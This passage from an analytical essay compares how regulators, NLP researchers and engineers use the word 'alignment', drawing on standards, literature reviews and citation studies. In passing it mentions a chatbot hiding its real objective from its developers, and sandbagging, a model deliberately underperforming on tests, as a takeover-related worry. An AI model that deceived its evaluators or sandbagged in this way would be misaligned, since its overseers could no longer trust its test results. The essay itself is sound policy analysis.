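A strong filter could also fail the refusal test. Even at BarrierSteer's lower strength, the smallest model refused 29% of harmless prompts, whereas the standard allows 5%. The standard uses different questions, so the rates might differ, but the gap is very large. Even if the chatbot passed every test, a regulator would not know how often the filter's toxicity labels differ from people's judgments.

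The car company can more plausibly claim that its car matches human intent, but only if that means the company's own intent. The company wanted the car to choose paths that raters like, and a high score shows that the car did so in recorded scenes. The passenger's intent is mostly unknown, because a route command specifies little about how the car should drive.

A rater score does not, however, show that a car respects human values. The fundamental rights in EU law include the right to life, which protects the cyclist as much as the passenger, yet Waymo's scoring method can reward a close pass more than waiting, as in the invented example. The Chinese list includes endangering another person's health, which a rater score does not rule out either. A regulator would not know how the car divides risk between people or what it does when other road users react to it. Vehicle safety standards require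 separate evidence about hazards, so calling a car "aligned" is not enough to meet them.

The robot company could say that its robot follows the developer's written rules fairly well on average. The company could not infer agreement with human values, because none of SafeVLA's five rules mentions people. A regulator would not know how bad the worst run was. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether a person could stop the robot, which is a problem under Framework 2.0's principle of human control.

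Calling a product aligned with "human intent" adds little to its test results if the developer's intent counts, because almost any product that passes its developer's own tests would qualify. If the claim is instead about "human values" in general, none of these tests comes close to establishing it. All three companies could make an informative claim by naming the standard, the test and the conditions, which the word "aligned" alone doesn't specify.

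### A broad word or a list of tests

One argument for the broad word is that governments can agree on it. The United States and China both endorsed the phrase "alignment with human intent" in 2023. They would probably have found it much harder to agree on a list of required values, and the Chinese standard's first group of risks would have been unacceptable to many of the other countries.

A broad term can also cover behaviour that nobody has thought to list. A chatbot could give acceptable answers to all the Chinese standard's questions while hiding its real objective from its developers. The Code, by contrast, requires companies to look for unexpected behaviour through open-ended testing, and its list of risk sources is explicitly incomplete. Samwald and colleagues also want people to interpret the chapter according to its purpose, so that it stays relevant as technology changes.

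The drawback is that different companies can measure different things. One might report how often its model follows users' instructions, and another how often its model refuses harmful requests. Both could call the result an alignment score, although training that improves one score can worsen the other. The AI Office could not tell from the two scores which model was safer. The ambiguity may also spread. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

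Named tests make comparison easier. Two assessors may disagree about a particular answer under the Chinese standard, but they know that at least 90% of answers have to pass. But developers can train for fixed tests. The standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve a model and then testing it again. If the provider reuses any of those questions to show compliance, a high score may partly reflect memorized answers. MindVLA-U1 gained much more on the driving scenes used in its training than on hidden ones. The Code handles this better because it lists keeping test data out of training as an example of good practice.

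Laws and guidance would probably work better if they used "misalignment" to tell companies what to look for, and specific properties, tests and limits to judge whether they have done enough. The Code already does much of this. Its main weakness is that each company writes its own description of how the model should behave and sets its own risk limits. The Chinese standard sets the same limits for every company, but mainly for harmful content.

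This division also makes a compliance dispute under the Code less likely to depend on the meaning of "alignment". A dispute about whether a company had tested its model well enough seems more likely. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risk whatever its cause, so it would not help a company to argue that its model was aligned because it had faithfully obeyed a criminal. If the list of risks is unclear, signatories have to interpret it in good faith, considering how likely and how severe the harm is.

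The word could matter more in advertising. Suppose the robot company promises that its robot is "aligned with human values", and the robot injures a child. The parents could argue that the promise was misleading. The company could reply that it used the phrase as robotics researchers do, to mean training a robot to break fewer safety rules. Both disputes are hypothetical, but the company could cite published research to support its reply.

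## Whether a shared word helps the fields work together

A company that defends its use of the word "aligned" by pointing to published research can choose from many meanings. Literature reviews suggest that even specialists often use the word without defining it. A shared word can still lead researchers in one field to useful methods in another, but it can also make people think they are working on the same problem when they are not.

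### What 172 papers mean by value alignment

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) wanted to define value alignment more precisely than existing definitions do. They searched Scopus for papers in English published up to November 2023 and got 734 results. They kept the 128 papers that discussed human values in the ethical sense, tried to define value alignment, and considered why it is hard to achieve, then added 44 from the bibliographies.

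One researcher then coded the papers, which means labelling passages by their content and grouping similar labels. For 85 papers the coding covered the full text, and for the other 87 only the abstract, introduction and conclusion. The labels formed six themes:

- why people work on value alignment, and how they approach it
- the challenges, such as reconciling different ethical systems
- values themselves, including how they depend on context and change over time
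- how people and AI systems learn values and reason with them
- how people and machines share information when they work together
- how developers design and test value-aligned systems

Definitions of value alignment varied widely. Some researchers treated it as coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, an approach that McKinlay and colleagues trace to the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Others stated a broad goal without explaining how to reach it, and some gave no definition.

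McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents that aims to "express and implement abstract values in diverse contexts". The process must allow for the cognitive limits of both sides and balance the conflicting demands of different groups' values. This definition is broader than almost any engineering use of the word. It suits recommender systems, whose users' preferences change, but it gives an engineer no test of whether a particular controller is aligned.

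The review also leaves out most engineers' work. McKinlay and colleagues kept only papers tagged as computer science, partly to remove engineering and mathematics papers that their broad search had picked up. Their ethical criterion also excludes human–robot studies in which "alignment" means only that a person and a machine coordinate their movements. The review is therefore a better guide to the research that engineers borrowed from than to what they did with it. Papers normally had to attempt a definition to be included, so the wider literature is probably even vaguer than this sample.

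### The most common target is "underspecified"

In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) examined "sociotechnical alignment", which concerns whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable, in natural language processing, the field that studies language models. They started with papers from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, and narrowed them down in stages.

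| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Papers with an abstract in English | 37,260 |
| Abstract matches at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "moral" or "preferences" | 1,089 |
| Groups of papers on other topics, such as medical text, removed | 790 |
| Annotators find a focus on alignment | 497 |
| Concerned with social desirability, and with text | 281 |

Three annotators read each paper's title and abstract and noted its alignment target, meaning the behaviour its authors wanted from the system. They used the label "underspecified" when the abstract did not make the target clear, and this was the most frequent label in the corpus, ahead of safety. Culture, sociodemographic factors, and bias and fairness followed, and a few papers had targets such as humour or verbosity.

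The annotators also found that papers used "values", "safety" and "fairness" in substantially different ways. Even after the automatic filtering, 293 of the 790 papers (37%) did not focus on alignment. Someone who searches for the word to find relevant work in another field will therefore also find many irrelevant papers.

Because a paper may state its target only after the abstract, Dönmez and Falenska read some of the papers more closely, including all those on values, morals and cultural norms. They found that researchers often did not specify whose values a system should follow, and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. In one group of 75 papers, alignment meant optimizing a model for people's preferences. These papers mostly used preference ratings without modelling the values or norms behind them.

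Many of the language researchers who popularized "alignment" had not specified what a system should align with, which makes it harder to accuse engineers of corrupting a clear term. Some engineering papers use narrow standards but state them more clearly. CBF-LLM names the classifier that scores its text, and SafeVLA lists five kinds of violation.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

Researchers can also share a word without reading one another's work. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Jha and colleagues report that it found high "citation homophily" in both fields, meaning that authors tend to cite work from their own community.

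To detect homophily, researchers have to compare citations with what chance would produce. Suppose safety papers make up 45% of a collection. If safety authors ignored the divide, about 45% of their citations within the collection would go to safety papers. If the actual figure were 80%, they would be favouring their own side.

Any such result depends on how the researchers sort the papers. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), Roytburg and Miller selected papers with a list of keywords and then had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classify each one as contributing mainly to ethics or to safety. *Whose Safety?* matched 4,317 of those papers to its own collection and compared the two classifications. The table leaves out 344 papers on explainability.

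| Roytburg and Miller's label | Ethics in *Whose Safety?* | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The two studies mostly agree about ethics but not about safety. Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and verification, which *Whose Safety?* counts as reliability. Even if reliability counts as safety, the two studies agree on only 58% of the "safety" papers. Many of the others use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. Agreement was 97% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but 37% at NeurIPS, a general machine-learning conference.

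When Jha and colleagues use Roytburg and Miller's result, they take "AI safety" to mean research on takeover avoidance and "AI ethics" to mean research on social judiciousness. If *Whose Safety?* is right, much of the "safety" group was working on neither. The divide between the groups may still be real, but the study would then be weaker evidence that people worried about takeover and people worried about social harm ignore one another. Roytburg and Miller did not study control engineering, vehicles or robotics, so their result can't show whether engineers read the alignment literature.

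### What the engineers cite

The reference lists of five papers discussed earlier give a small illustration of what engineers read. The table shows whether each paper cites Russell, InstructGPT, other research on human preferences that Christiano co-wrote, or writing on the risk of an AI takeover.

| Paper | Russell | Christiano on preferences | InstructGPT | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
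| Control survey (Rodríguez Abella and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controller tuning, 2025 (Krupa and colleagues) | No | Yes | No | No |
| VL-DPO (Xu and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ShieldVLA (Tayal and Nambi) | No | No | No | No |
| *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All five papers cite something that Christiano co-wrote. In ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) when they warn that a single collision can cause irreversible failure. The engineers took methods from alignment researchers but did not adopt Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment or the competing one by Leike and colleagues, and none of the five papers cites either definition.

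The control survey cites 119 references, five of them in its section on safety and alignment. One is InstructGPT, and the other four describe ways to steer a model while it generates text. A control engineer who learned about alignment from this section would see it as a problem of feedback and toxic outputs, and would not learn that the word once referred mainly to machines more capable than people.

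Bajcsy and Fisac are the exception, unsurprisingly, since their paper proposes joining the two fields. They cite both Wiener's 1960 article and Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Jha and colleagues place in the literature on takeover. The Peking University survey of alignment also draws on the older work, citing Leike and colleagues for its definition.

The five papers were chosen to illustrate different uses of the word, so they are not a representative sample. Some conference papers also have little room for history, and Krupa and colleagues cite only 30 works. The traffic-light study cites both Wiener and Russell, which shows that engineers can use the older literature when it is relevant to their question.

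### Cooperation without agreement

People can cooperate without agreeing on what their shared terms mean. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how this worked at a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Scientists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators helped build its collection for different reasons. The same dead animal could be evidence about evolution to a zoologist and income to a trapper.

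Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary object" for something loose enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all of them to recognize as the same thing. "Alignment" seems to work like this in diplomacy. For example, the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions alignment with human intent.

The museum relied on looseness and on standard procedures, under which collectors recorded details such as where and when they had caught an animal. A trapper did not need to understand the zoologists' theories, but the zoologists had little use for an animal without those records.

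In engineering, shared mathematics does much to help the fields work together. Krupa and colleagues model an operator's choices with the same formula that RLHF developers use for labelers' choices. Machine-learning researchers have adopted barrier functions from control engineers. In both cases, a researcher can check whether the method works without deciding what "aligned" should mean.

Context also makes some of the ambiguity harmless. For example, an engineer is unlikely to confuse the two meanings in Xu and colleagues' paper on VL-DPO. The paper mostly uses "alignment" for agreement with human driving preferences, but its review of earlier work also uses "aligning" for matching a network's representation of a road scene to numbers derived from a language model.

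Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal shows that closer cooperation might require each field to supply what the other lacks. They think control engineers have good tools for analysing feedback between a machine and its surroundings but rigid models of how people behave, while AI researchers have much richer models of people but no mature way to analyse how a system and its user influence each other over time.

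Bajcsy and Fisac combine them by borrowing the "operational design domain", the engineering term for the conditions and behaviour under which a system should be safe. For a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, these include limits on each plane's thrust and angle of attack. For a chatbot, they would include assumptions about what its users might do. Like the collectors' records, a statement of these conditions lets people from another field check a claim. Someone who studies children could challenge the assumptions about users without knowing any control theory.

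### When progress in one sense is a setback in another

A loose term causes more trouble if work that serves one meaning harms another. Jha and colleagues' main example is research that makes language models invent fewer facts but may also increase the risk of takeover.

The disagreement comes from two ideas of where danger lies. A system can cause harm through incompetence, as when a model repeats false information from its training data, or it could cause harm by being very competent at pursuing the wrong thing. A model with a more accurate picture of its own situation makes fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. Someone worried about takeover might therefore oppose the improvement unless developers added specific countermeasures.

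Their second reason is that checking whether a system does a task is easier than checking that it avoids every possible failure. Jha and colleagues mention OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which invented facts more often than the earlier GPT-4.5. A developer who measured only mathematical ability could count such models as progress and miss the new errors.

These conflicts show that some methods involve a trade-off, not that the goals contradict each other. Jha and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no single idea of alignment can unite the three senses, which they compare to "red all over" and "green all over", descriptions that cannot both be true of one object. Making a car lighter saves fuel but may protect its passengers less in a crash, yet a car can be both economical and safe, and a buyer can want both. Similarly, one AI system could be reliable, socially harmless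 and uninterested in taking over.

A team that improves a model's reliability cannot assume that it has also helped people who worry about AI takeover, even if both groups call their work alignment. It is still unknown how often improving reliability makes takeover harder to prevent, or the reverse.

Engineers have already measured some trade-offs between safety and usefulness. Stronger steering in BarrierSteer made a model safer but less useful, whereas SafeVLA made a robot safer without reducing how many tasks it completed. These experiments did not test for scheming, but they show that whether two goals conflict can depend on the method.

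### Recommendations, and what they would cost

Jha and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Researchers should keep goals for society separate from the properties they want a model to have.
- They should be open about differences in method, such as how far each side relies on speculation about future systems.
- They should state what they are aligning and to what, and major conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment.
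- They should use more specific terms, such as "preference alignment" for experiments on the apparent preferences of current models.
- They should explain the differences to policymakers and the public.

The first recommendation addresses a less obvious kind of confusion, in which researchers agree on a social goal but not on which behaviour to train. Suppose researchers want to prevent "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of society. Some might train chatbots to flatter users less and correct their false beliefs more often. Others might object that this gives AI companies the power to override what users believe.

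Separate reviewers are a more doubtful idea. Jha and colleagues argue that different kinds of alignment need different expertise, and consider Roytburg and Miller's proposals for unifying safety and ethics research premature. Specialists would probably judge the details of a method better. But researchers can also make mistakes because they don't know a neighbouring field, as when Perrier's control model penalized text for being less toxic than required. An expert in constraints might catch that error, while an expert in human values might notice that a driving score leaves out the cyclist. Papers that borrow from two fields would benefit from a reviewer from each.

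The other half of that recommendation takes little effort. If each paper named the system and the standard in a sentence, readers would know that "aligned" means a toxicity score below a limit in one paper and agreement with raters' grades in another. Dönmez and Falenska also want researchers to justify the standard, apply it consistently in data, training and evaluation, and limit their claims to the people their data represents. For a driving model trained on Waymo's grades, that last requirement would mean claiming agreement with Waymo's raters instead of with "human preferences".

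The meaning policymakers give "alignment" affects which tests they require. Jha and colleagues point out that testing a model for demographic bias requires different methods from testing its ability to copy itself, but that the EU's AI Act does not distinguish between kinds of alignment when it discusses evaluation. A careful auditor could therefore still test for the wrong thing. The Code of Practice reduces this risk by listing several harmful tendencies separately, though a company still has to decide which tests suit each one.
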